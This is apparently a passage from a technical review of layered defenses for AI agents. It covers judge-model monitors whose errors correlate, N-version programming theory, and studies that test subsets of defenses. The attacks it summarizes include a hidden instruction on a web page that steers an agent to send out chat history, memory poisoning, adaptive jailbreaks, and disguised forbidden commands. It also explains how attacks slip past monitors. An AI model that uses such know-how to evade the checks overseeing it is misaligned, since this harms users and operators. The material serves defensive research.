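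Hossain and colleagues did get more varied errors by mixing strong language models with weak ones. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small judges were often wrong, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves.

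### Independent errors and useful layers

A layer can err independently of every other layer and still be too inaccurate to use, as a coin toss would be. Yang's scores deliberately leave out accuracy because they compare a stack with independent layers of the same average quality. On the 189 actions from outside the rule layer's field, involving areas such as cloud identity, databases and software supply chains, the rules missed 46 of the 87 that should have been blocked (52.9%). On the other two collections, they missed about 6%.

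A layer like that lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if its errors are independent. In the collection of 630 actions, rule-plus-judge stacks beat pairs of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons under the strict count. On the unfamiliar collection, the rule-plus-judge stacks won only one of 12 comparisons, and the pairs of judges won nine. A developer who adds a rule layer because it fails differently still has to check that its rules cover what the agent does.

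Improving one layer's score may not improve the stack. Yang's package of cloud-service rules cut the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But on the unfamiliar collection, each of the four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the package newly caught. When Yang added the rule layer to each possible group of three judges, the layer stopped the same extra actions with or without the package.

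The package raised the correlation between the rules and the judges because it removed only misses that the judges didn't share, which left the joint misses as a larger part of the remainder. This was one package, and most of its catches came from one collection, so other additions may do better.

A defense with low accuracy can still catch attacks that more accurate ones miss. A blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Under the strict count, it still caught two or three that any given group of three judges had missed. The gain is small, and any false alarms from the blocklist would count against it, but a ranking by accuracy would have predicted no gain.

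### When "send to review" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 returned a review verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with two to 17 for each of the other judges and three for the rule layer. It missed eight actions (1.4%) if a review counts as a catch, which makes it by far the most accurate layer, but 55 (9.8%) if a review counts as a miss, which is close to the other judges' miss rates.

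How much a fourth judge adds depends on the same choice. On the primary count, the three Anthropic judges together missed 26 actions, of which GPT-5.5 stopped 21 and the rule layer 22. However, eight of GPT-5.5's 21 stops were reviews. On the strict count, the three judges missed 32 actions, of which GPT-5.5 stopped 13 and the rule layer 28.

Three more conclusions changed when catches were counted differently. GPT-5.5's errors had been the least related to those of the other judges, but they no longer stood out. The apparent benefit of a second vendor shrank. Rule-plus-judge stacks went from having a significant advantage over pairs of judges in six of 12 comparisons to having an advantage in all 12. In all five cases, counting reviews as catches favored the judge that deferred most often.

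Yang had no human reviewers, so could not determine which count is right. If reviewers did no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would stop about six of GPT-5.5's 47 escalations, and the strict count would be much more accurate. A security team with time to investigate might stop most of them. An agent running unattended overnight can still use reviews if it waits for an answer, but waiting delays its work.

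### Why separately built components fail together

Engineers met the same problem decades earlier with redundant software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes the majority's answer. Its advocates assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, instructed not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, after which the researchers ran all of them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or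 more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if the versions had the same individual failure rates and failed independently.

Programmers at different universities had the same failures, so common teaching doesn't explain them. Some came from the same misconception. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at the program's limited precision. The programmers also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

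Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the teams. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all programs that teams might write which would fail on it. On any particular input, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance of a joint failure on an unknown input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

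joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive. When difficulty varies, programs drawn from the same population fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. This holds even when failures are rare, because the excess depends on how unevenly they are spread across inputs.

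The argument also applies to judges. In an invented example, 90% of attacks are easy and each of two judges misses 3% of them, while 10% are hard and each judge misses 73%. Each judge then misses 10% of all attacks, and their errors on any given attack are independent. Both judges miss the same attack 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73², or 5.4%, of the time. This is more than five times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, and close to what Yang observed for Haiku and Opus.

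Redundancy can still help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a less famous result of the missile experiment: systems that took a majority vote among three of the versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a developer with one particular stack can't rely on the average.

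The variance result applies only to components built in the same way, for which the same inputs are hard. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) use a more general version for two intrusion detectors, A and B, which watch a computer network for signs of attack. Each detector has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both miss an attack is the product of their separate miss probabilities plus the covariance between the two functions. If the attacks that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer attacks than it would if the detectors failed independently.

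They distinguish three ways of seeking such differences. Designers can keep the components separate, as with programming teams that don't talk to each other. They can force the components to work by different methods. Or they can tailor each layer to the attacks most likely to get past the others. Buying judges from two vendors is close to the first approach, since both are general chat models reading the same text. Pairing a judge with fixed rules forces a difference in method. The cloud package's rules weren't tailored to attacks the judges were likely to miss, so they caught actions the judges could already recognize.

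### Hard attacks or shared blind spots

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for any detector to recognize, or because both models share a weakness. Replacing one judge with another kind of detector could help a great deal if the models share a weakness, but it won't help much if the action itself is hard to recognize.

Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' excess joint misses comes from difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty as the share of other layers that got it wrong. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the excess on the primary count and 61.8% on the strict count. When it also included the rule layer's errors, the figures fell to 31.8% and 48.1%. The data don't show which version is right.

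A larger sample wouldn't fix this problem, because it comes from the method. Nobody can observe an action's difficulty directly, so researchers estimate it from the failures of other detectors. If those detectors are also language models, a weakness that all language models share will look like difficulty. Detectors that work differently, such as the rules, are a poor guide to what is hard for a judge, so relying on them will make real difficulty look like a shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into a similar limit with a seven-member stack of jailbreak defenses.

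Hossain and colleagues used the errors of small open-weight judges to adjust for difficulty, and on one dataset the correlation between frontier judges hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. The small judges shared few errors with the frontier judges even before the adjustment, so the questions that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for strong models. The result might also reflect a weakness particular to frontier models. The researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

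Yang also tested whether disguised or indirect commands fooled all the judges in the same way, which should have made joint misses more common on those commands. Joint misses were less common on them, although the test for the most heavily disguised commands rested on at most three joint misses per pair. Knight and Leveson also had competing explanations. Some parts of the missile problem may have been harder for everyone, or testing may have removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones.

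### Measuring by type of attack

A developer can choose between layers without knowing why they miss the same attacks, as long as the tests record which attacks each layer misses. Littlewood and Strigini recommend recording misses by type of attack, because an average over all types hides the differences that let one detector catch what another misses. They also warn that the two best individual detectors may not make the best pair.

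Suppose half of all attacks hide instructions in email and half hide them in code, and that detectors' errors are independent within each type. Detector A misses 2% of email attacks and 40% of code attacks. Detector B misses 40% of email attacks and 2% of code attacks. Detector C has the same miss rates as A. Each detector misses 21% of attacks overall, but A and B together miss 0.8%, while A and C together miss 8%. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give 4.4% for any pair.

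The breakdown also shows how a pair's joint miss rate depends on the mix of attacks. If every attack came through code, A and C would jointly miss 16%, while A and B would still miss 0.8%. Yang's correlations, like any measured on a fixed set of actions, hold only for the mix tested, and attackers control that mix. An attacker who knew the layers would look for actions that all of them miss.

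## Whether a full stack blocks more than its best parts

Layers in a stack can cover different threats or back each other up against the same one. A layer that covers a threat no other layer covers will usually stop more attacks than a backup layer, which stops only the attacks the other layer misses, and there may be very few of those. When a full stack shows a large gain, it matters whether the gain came from covering more threats or from adding backup.

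*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of guardrails from Meta that provide both backup and coverage. In one example, a hidden instruction on a travel blog tells a trip-planning agent to send the user's chat history to an outside server. A small classifier called PromptGuard scans the page for typical jailbreak wording. If it misses the instruction, a second guardrail, AlignmentCheck, provides backup by using a larger model to read the agent's reasoning and stopping the run when the agent turns from planning a trip to summarizing private chats. In the other example, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web post. PromptGuard finds nothing because there is no attack, but a code scanner called CodeShield rejects the query. CodeShield adds coverage of a different kind of risk, and a test made up only of hostile web pages would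 capture little of this benefit.

### Covering different threats

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* gives the clearest numbers on coverage, but they need careful reading. The targets were four small server programs that imitate LLM applications. An automated scanner sent each one variants of 17 attack probes and recorded a finding whenever a response showed a vulnerability. It recorded 40 findings for the undefended target, 25 for the target with only a refusal filter, 6 for the one with only budget controls, and none for the one with the full stack.

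The refusal filter, which compared requests with eight text patterns, removed all 12 jailbreak findings and all three system prompt leaks. The budget controls capped response length, allowed only one model and limited each sender to five requests per second. They left only six findings, all about tools that anyone could list without logging in. The full stack removed those too, because it also required authentication for the tools.

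The budget controls removed every jailbreak finding without the refusal filter, but they don't detect jailbreaks. The scanner sent its probes in quick succession, and the rate limit cut it off before many of them could work. An attacker who sent one request at a time would not have hit that limit, so these counts don't show that the refusal filter is unnecessary.

A second test avoided this problem by sending requests slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. It used 60 attack templates and five paraphrases of each, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The refusal filter blocked six of the 60 originals and five of the 300 paraphrases. On the paraphrases, its block rate fell from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks and from 25% to zero for attempts to extract the system prompt. The budget controls blocked nothing in either set, and the full stack blocked exactly as much as the refusal filter alone.

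The full stack's other controls couldn't raise the block rate here, because authentication protects the tools, which these requests didn't touch, and removing credentials from a response doesn't count as a block. A real Gemini model behind the same defenses gave the same rates, although the test recognized refusals by a fixed phrase and may have missed any that Gemini worded differently. The zero findings in the first test therefore show that the stack could handle those 17 probes on synthetic targets, but they are little evidence of how it would handle other attacks in the same categories.

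*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a more realistic target, a system of six cooperating agents that analyzes financial documents. An orchestrator assigns work to the other agents, which do jobs such as retrieving filings, running calculations and checking compliance. Paul and Nandy tried 14 attack routes with 50 prompts each, ran every route on three models, and reported the highest success rate.

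One study tested four defenses, first individually and then together. Signed messages let an agent verify who sent it an instruction. A sanitizer checks everything that enters or leaves an agent. Role-based access gives each agent only the tools for its own job, and an anomaly detector watches for unusual message traffic.

| Defense added | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination | All 14 routes |
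|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Sanitizer | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Role-based access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
| Anomaly detector | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last column averages the category rates, weighted by the number of routes in each. Paul and Nandy report a fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, but their category figures for the full stack average 3.2%. Both figures are far below the 18% that remains with the sanitizer, the best single defense. In slides for an ICML 2026 workshop, Paul and Nandy also claim more broadly that no single mechanism is trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

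Most of the full stack's gain comes from having a good defense for each category. With only the best defense in each category, the average attack success rate would already be 6.3%. The full stack lowers it to 3.2% because the defenses back each other up. That halves the attacks that still get through, so it is worth having, but it is a small part of the total improvement. Role-based access is not the best defense in any category, although Paul and Nandy found that it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

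Two things limit these results. Paul and Nandy refined their prompts against the agents' system prompts but did not adapt them to the four defenses. They also tested no pairs or trios of defenses, so it is unclear from their figures whether three would have done as well as all four.

Defenses run one at a time also leave fixed gaps in coverage. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five defenses and found that none covered all four kinds of attack: hostile text in tool results, hostile text in tool descriptions, malicious code in add-on skills, and malicious code in the tools themselves.

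Two of the defenses each reduced attacks that the other mostly missed. When the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a detector that reads tool text cut the success rate of attacks through tool results from 90% to 29.5%, but attacks through tool code still succeeded 99.5% of the time. A defense that scans and repairs code before the task starts cut the success rate of attacks through tool code from 100% to zero and of attacks through skills from 94.5% to 5%, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 90.5% of the time.

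Fu and colleagues conclude that agents need layered defenses, but they report no results for combined defenses. If the text detector and the code scanner worked as well together as they do separately, the four kinds of attack would succeed about 24% of the time on average, compared with 47% for the code scanner alone. The same calculation predicts a smaller drop for GLM-5.2, from 13% to 8%, because that model already resisted most hostile text in tool results.

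Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, tested a growing stack of defenses on 80 hand-written cases for an agent gateway called OpenClaw. Text rules alone blocked 18 of the 44 attacks. Checks at ten points in the agent's loop raised the total to 20, and a scanner that can consult a language model about suspicious tool results raised it to 24. A final configuration with a policy layer for tool calls blocked 42.

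The last step raised the number of blocked attacks from 24 to 42. All 18 of the additional attacks were tool-abuse cases, such as calls from unauthorized users, which only the policy layer handled. On the remaining cases, the final configuration did no better than the one before it. The scanner, which backs up the text rules, had earlier added four blocked attacks. Li calls the results preliminary, and with so few cases the exact figures don't matter much, but a reader who saw only the totals could easily take the increase as evidence that redundant layers help.

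### Backing each other up

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested backup in much more detail, on jailbreaks, where every layer faces the same threat. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that resists jailbreaks poorly, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b, an open model of the same size that refuses more readily. The safeguards were:

- a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe
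- a filter that looks for improbable text
- a simpler statistical check for odd strings of characters
- two probes that read the target model's internal activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses

An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests in three independent runs. It knew which defense it faced and adapted its prompts to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each safeguard that had an adjustable threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. Any safeguard in the full stack could block a prompt.

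Three different quantities describe how safeguards fail. Shared vulnerability by behavior measures whether an attacker who targets two safeguards separately gets the same harmful requests past both. Shared failure on one prompt, which the joint-miss formula requires, measures whether two safeguards miss the identical text. The breach rate of the assembled stack measures how often an attacker who targets the whole stack succeeds.

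The number of shared vulnerabilities doesn't measure how many requests would get past the safeguards combined. A request counts as a shared vulnerability if an attacker can get it past the text filter with one wording and past the guard model with another, even if each safeguard would have caught the prompt that beat the other.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, success against one safeguard had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65 with success against the other among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model. The attacker's three runs against the model with no safeguards were correlated about as strongly, with an average of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so two runs tend to succeed on the same ones whatever defenses are present.

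Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded 0.62, and by at most 0.026, well within the variation between runs. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs. The safeguards didn't fail independently, but the experiment couldn't show that any two shared a weakness specific to that pair. A developer could not have used these correlations to find a near-duplicate layer to drop.

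To measure how often safeguards fail on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each one on the same 800 attack prompts. The text filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the undefended model's responses, not because they shared a blind spot. The character check blocked seven prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. Most of the correlations showed which safeguards were doing nothing at their chosen thresholds. Scoring the undefended model on the same prompts showed this, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend that other researchers do it too.

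A defense can block many prompts without preventing many successful attacks. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

The results for the assembled stacks on Vicuna are more useful to a developer. With no safeguards, the attacker succeeded 74% of the time.

| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Assembled stack |
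|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Text filter + character check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle probe + early probe | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe + refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Character check + aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

The guard model alone cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six safeguards lowered it to 2%. In 300 attempts, that is seven successes instead of nine, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the four pairs blocked more attacks than its stronger member did alone. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together blocked somewhat more attacks than the best of them did alone, so combining several weak safeguards can help, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

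On Llama-2, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time with no safeguards, 1% with the guard model alone, and never in 300 attempts with all seven safeguards. When the other six were used together without the guard model, 6% of attacks succeeded, no better than the 5% with the refusal prompt alone.

A language model graded the responses, and one of the researchers checked 618 of them, mostly difficult cases. The researcher counted 494 successful attacks among these, and the model counted 402. Errors of that size can't explain the gap between 74% and 3%, but they could affect the small differences among the weaker safeguards.

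### Why separate tests flatter a stack

The predictions in the table count a request as breached only if the attacker got it past every member in the separate tests. Five of the six stacks did worse than predicted when the attacker faced the whole stack. In the sixth, the guard model let too few attacks succeed for the comparison to be informative. The stack of six safeguards without the guard model was predicted to improve on its best member by about 17 percentage points, but it improved by about seven.

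Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between defenses, which separate tests can't detect. Their figures also point to chance as a simpler cause. The attacker's search is partly random, so it may fail on a request in one run and succeed in the next. A prediction that requires the attack to succeed in every separate run counts these chance failures as protection.

Neither the text filter nor the character check blocked any of the 100 prompts that the attacker had optimized against it, so testing them separately was in effect running the attack twice more against an undefended model. If each run succeeds on 74% of requests and the runs have a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 of the requests, or 67%. Two layers that do nothing would therefore appear to cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 67%. The real attacker has to succeed only once against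 the stack, and does so 74% of the time.

Multiplying the members' attack success rates would be worse still. Six useless layers would appear to reduce attack success to 0.74⁶, or 16%, because the calculation counts attacks that fail without any defense as blocked by each layer.

Separate tests also don't measure how a stack holds up when someone attacks all of it, because an attacker working on one defense has no reason to look for prompts that get past every defense at once. In every comparison that Alotaibi and Ahmed could measure, predictions based on separate tests were too optimistic about the stack. Such predictions could in principle be too pessimistic, since prompts that pass every check may be very rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed still recommend separate tests as an easy way to find out which layers have any effect, but advise against combining the results into an estimate for the stack.

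The 24% estimate for the two defenses that Fu and colleagues tested also assumes that neither defense affects the other, and only a test of the pair could confirm that. It is probably less misleading than a prediction about two jailbreak filters, because the text detector and the code scanner stop largely different attacks.

### A different attacker, a different best layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested each safeguard on Vicuna against a second attacker, a language model that rewrote its prompts based on the target's replies. This attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts per request as the first, and it succeeded 22% of the time against the undefended model.

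| Safeguard | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Text filter | 72% | 24% |

After the first test, the guard model looked like the only safeguard worth keeping. But the second attacker got past it in 58 of 300 attempts, compared with 67 when there was no defense. The refusal prompt had been useless against the first attacker but was the best safeguard against the second, though it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. A developer who had kept only the guard model based on the first test would have removed the refusal prompt.

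The text filter is a more extreme case. It blocked all 100 prompts that carried a machine-generated string of characters and none of the 100 fluent prompts from the first attacker. Layers that look redundant under one attack can therefore stop different attackers, and the 2% for the full stack applies only to the attacker it was measured against. The best subset also depends on the attack, so a developer should test a subset against more than one kind of attack before choosing it.

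These results carry over to agents only in part. In a single-turn jailbreak, the attacker sends one prompt and succeeds if the model writes something harmful. All seven safeguards work on the prompt, the model or its response. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text also has to lead to an action, which a rule layer or sandbox can still stop. The experiment didn't test limits on actions, such as removing an agent's send function, so it can't show how much such a limit would add to a detector.

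Alotaibi and Ahmed's points about measurement should carry over to agents. Two detectors that read the same hostile email are much like two jailbreak filters, and an attacker who can practice against an agent's whole stack will do so. But Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the pattern holds for prompt injection, multi-turn conversations, or frontier models. They also used small, old models, and a model that resists more attacks by itself leaves fewer for any layer to stop.

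### Testing every subset

The most direct way to find out whether a full stack blocks more than its best parts is to test every combination. A stack of n layers has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, including the full stack. Three layers give 7 combinations, seven layers give 127, and Chu's ten controls would give 1,023. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* suggests that researchers with many defense families use a fractional design, which tests a planned selection of the combinations.

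In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested all seven combinations of three defense layers on a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The first layer screens the user's message. The second marks where each part of the context came from, so that text from a document can't override the operator's instructions. The third checks the answer before the user receives it. Averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no defense, 22.4% with the best pair of layers and 11.3% with all three.

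The full stack was the best configuration, letting through half as many attacks as the best pair. Broader coverage probably explains some of the improvement, because the test included both attacks typed by the user and attacks hidden in documents, and the first layer doesn't check documents. Ahmed and colleagues also designed the layers to share information. When the first layer flags a message as suspicious, it passes a warning to the third, so removing the first layer also weakens the third layer's check on the answer. Layers bought from different vendors may not share information this way, so stacking them could help less.

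*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found a substantial gain from a third layer. A content filter reduced the success of simple attacks by 78% but sophisticated attacks by only 42%, while a set of guardrails reduced both by 62% to 67%. A final check on the model's response then stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed the other two layers.

A single layer was enough against a narrower threat. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could make a model reveal secrets. An output filter alone prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack without the filter, made up of defenses that relied on the model's own behavior, still leaked. Its worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10 for severity, whereas each of those defenses alone had allowed a leak of 0.9 or higher.

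An output filter suits this threat because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear, whereas nobody can list every email an agent should not send. Where such a filter works, the best subset can be a single layer. In that test, the filter left no leaks for the other defenses to prevent.

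## What a further layer adds once the known attacks are blocked

A layer can only stop attacks that reach it. If a configuration already stops every attack in a test, the next layer's marginal gain is zero. Because of this floor effect, the test gives the same result for a useless layer as for one that would have stopped every attack sent to it. This happened with the output filter that prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks and with the simple sanitizer that, according to *AgentDrift*, brought attack success to zero on four public benchmarks.

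A stack that blocks every attack in a test may still have a true attack success rate above zero. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a 95% interval around a proportion, gives an upper limit of 3.84 / (n + 3.84) for the true rate after zero successes in n independent attempts. That limit is 11.4% for 30 attempts, 3.7% for 100 and 0.03% for 15,000. A stack that lets through 2% of attacks would block all of them in about 13% of tests with 100 attempts. In those tests, a layer that stopped the remaining 2% would seem to add nothing.

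### Layers with nothing left to stop

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false passages that an agent stores and later retrieves as if they were facts. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps such passages but attaches a cryptographically signed label to those that look poisoned, so that retrieval can skip them. Saidi tested it on 100 questions, each with five planted passages, adding the defenses one at a time.

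| Defenses running | Questions for which the agent retrieved poison | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 94 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Signed labels | 0 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Labels and a detector that runs at query time | 0 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Labels, detector and a step that withholds suspect passages | 0 of 100 | 69 of 100 |

For every question, the model received the same prompt with and without the detector, so the six extra correct answers recorded with the detector must come from variation in the model's output or in the grading. There was never a passage to withhold, so the test doesn't show whether the withholding step works.

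The test also favored the labels. Saidi had calibrated the labeling on the same 100 questions, and the system labels passages as likely poison only when several from one session share an unusual opening. A lone suspicious passage gets at most a caution at query time. Every question came with five planted passages, so the test never covered a single planted passage, the case where a query-time detector seems most likely to help.

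A test can also start with no defenses in place. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) presents a defense with three components that act just before a tool call runs. Path confinement traces where the call's data came from and cuts paths that lead from an untrusted or secret source to a harmful effect. Effect verification checks what the call would do against what the user's request authorizes, and it can restore an authorized call that path confinement blocked. Boundary adaptation works at the point of execution and mainly reduces unnecessary refusals. Li and colleagues tested all eight combinations, from no components to all three, on 1,167 cases.

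On two benchmarks, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and the enhanced version of InjecAgent, no attack succeeded under any combination of components, even with no defense, so these results can't show what any component does. They probably reflect the cases or setup of the component study, because on the full benchmarks the most successful group of attacks against the same undefended model worked 88.5% of the time on ASB and 79.1% on InjecAgent. In the component study, the undefended agent also completed none of the ASB user tasks, so it was unlikely to complete the attacker's tasks either.

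Other benchmarks did separate the components. The table shows two of them, AgentDojo and PASB (another set of agent attacks), next to ASB.

| Components running | ASB attack success | PASB attack success | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4% | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path confinement | 0% | 31.0% | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect verification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64.6% |
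| Effect verification and boundary adaptation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.2% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% |

On AgentDojo, path confinement and effect verification each reduce attack success to zero on their own. If both are removed from the full defense, leaving only boundary adaptation, 33.3% of attacks succeed. Removing just one doesn't change attack success, so a researcher who removed layers one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The two layers do differ in task completion, because path confinement alone also blocks most of the user's work.

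No smaller combination beat the full defense on any benchmark, but several tied with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they found no security benefit unique to the full combination. The closest competitor, effect verification with boundary adaptation, fell short only on WASP, a set of web-browsing attacks, where the sample is so small that a few successful attacks would explain the gap.

### A policy alone and a policy with detectors

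Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared a permission policy alone with the same policy plus two defenses. The policy's rules allow only the calls a given task needs and restrict where confidential data can go. The first added defense is spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. The second is a detector, which is the agent's own model prompted to act as a classifier. They ran 13 tasks on two small open models, with 156 attack runs and 78 ordinary runs per configuration.

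| Model and defense | Attacks that reached their goal | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no defense | 66% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, spotlighting and detector | 10% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, policy | 1.3% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, policy with spotlighting and detector | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defense | 86% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, policy | 7.7% | 99% |
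| Qwen2.5-7B, policy with spotlighting and detector | 0% | 100% |

With the 7B model, the policy let through 12 of the 156 attacks. All 12 came from one task, in which the agent writes a status report and the attacker wants the report to be false. The policy has to permit the report, and a rule about which calls are permitted can't separate false reports from true ones. Adding spotlighting and the detector blocked these attacks with no measured loss of performance on ordinary work.

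With the 1.5B model, the policy let through only two attacks. The extra defenses stopped both, but the agent then completed about 21 fewer of the 78 ordinary tasks. On these attacks, the extra defenses are hard to justify for the 1.5B model but well worth adding for the other, although no attack succeeds against either model's full stack.

As in Anthropic's tester study, the gain from a layer also depends on which layers are already running. On the 7B model, spotlighting and the detector stopped every attack without the policy, so a developer who started with them would measure no gain from adding it. The policy's limits hold even when the model fails to recognize an attack, so this result doesn't make it the weaker choice. All the attacks were also fixed in advance, and a layer that adds nothing against them may still help against new ones.

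Aljumaily and colleagues tested human approval only in simulation, with assumed figures for how often a reviewer misses an attack and how quickly the reviewer tires. Requiring approval for the most severe actions added nothing to a complete policy, because the policy already blocked every harmful action of that severity. When they removed policy rules at random, approval did help. With each rule having a 60% chance of being present, approval lowered the average harm caused by a fully compromised model from 3.21 to 2.73 on a ten-point scale.

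A second approval rule required approval for milder actions once the agent had read untrusted text. This helped even with a complete policy, cutting the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%, because the reviewer now checked actions that the policy had to permit, such as writing the report. The exact figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer, but the difference between the two approval rules depends less on them, since only the second rule covers actions that the policy permits.

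### A last layer that made a difference

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), the last layer still had many attacks left to stop. Jing added controls around an agent that runs commands on a computer and tested them on 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden command. Direct execution let through 98.3% of the attempts, a gate that matched text patterns let through 43.6%, and the full set of approval controls let through 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox to the approval controls reduced the number of successful attempts from 36 to nine (7.7%).

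The last figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, so Jing also ran 88 of the commands with the real sandbox on and then off. Of these, 45 failed with the sandbox on but ran with it off, and none did the reverse.

Other controls may also stop some of the 45. The switch turned off requests for approval too, although approval accounted for only four refusals in the full run of 94 commands with the sandbox on. More importantly, Jing used the sandbox's own runner and doesn't list refusals by the policy gate among the outcomes, so the 45 seem to include commands that the gate would have blocked anyway. The gain on top of the gate is probably closer to the 27 of 117 from the modeled sandbox. That is still a large gain for a final layer, and it is consistent with how the two controls work. The gate checks what the agent proposes, while the sandbox limits which files the running command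 can change, however the command is written.

Jing also added a layer that checks whether the file about to run is identical to the one the gate approved. The success rate of the 117 disguised commands stayed at 30.8%, since most of them don't involve swapping an approved file. On 31 attacks that alter an action after approval or misuse the approval itself, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. A developer who had tested only disguised commands would have dropped the check as redundant, even though their success rate could still have fallen.

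### Aiming attacks at one layer

Researchers can avoid these zeros by writing, for each layer, attacks that the other layers shouldn't be able to stop. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) does this for COBRA, a defense for agents that operate websites through the screen. It divides 199 attack cases into nine suites, each aimed at one component. For example, one suite targets the limits on which sites the agent may contact, and another targets the check that a tool's description hasn't changed since the user approved it.

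No attack succeeded against the complete defense, but when only the targeted component was turned off, between 55% and 100% of the attacks in each suite succeeded. Each component therefore stops some attacks that the rest of the defense misses. Testing only the complete defense would not have shown this, because all nine results would have been zero.

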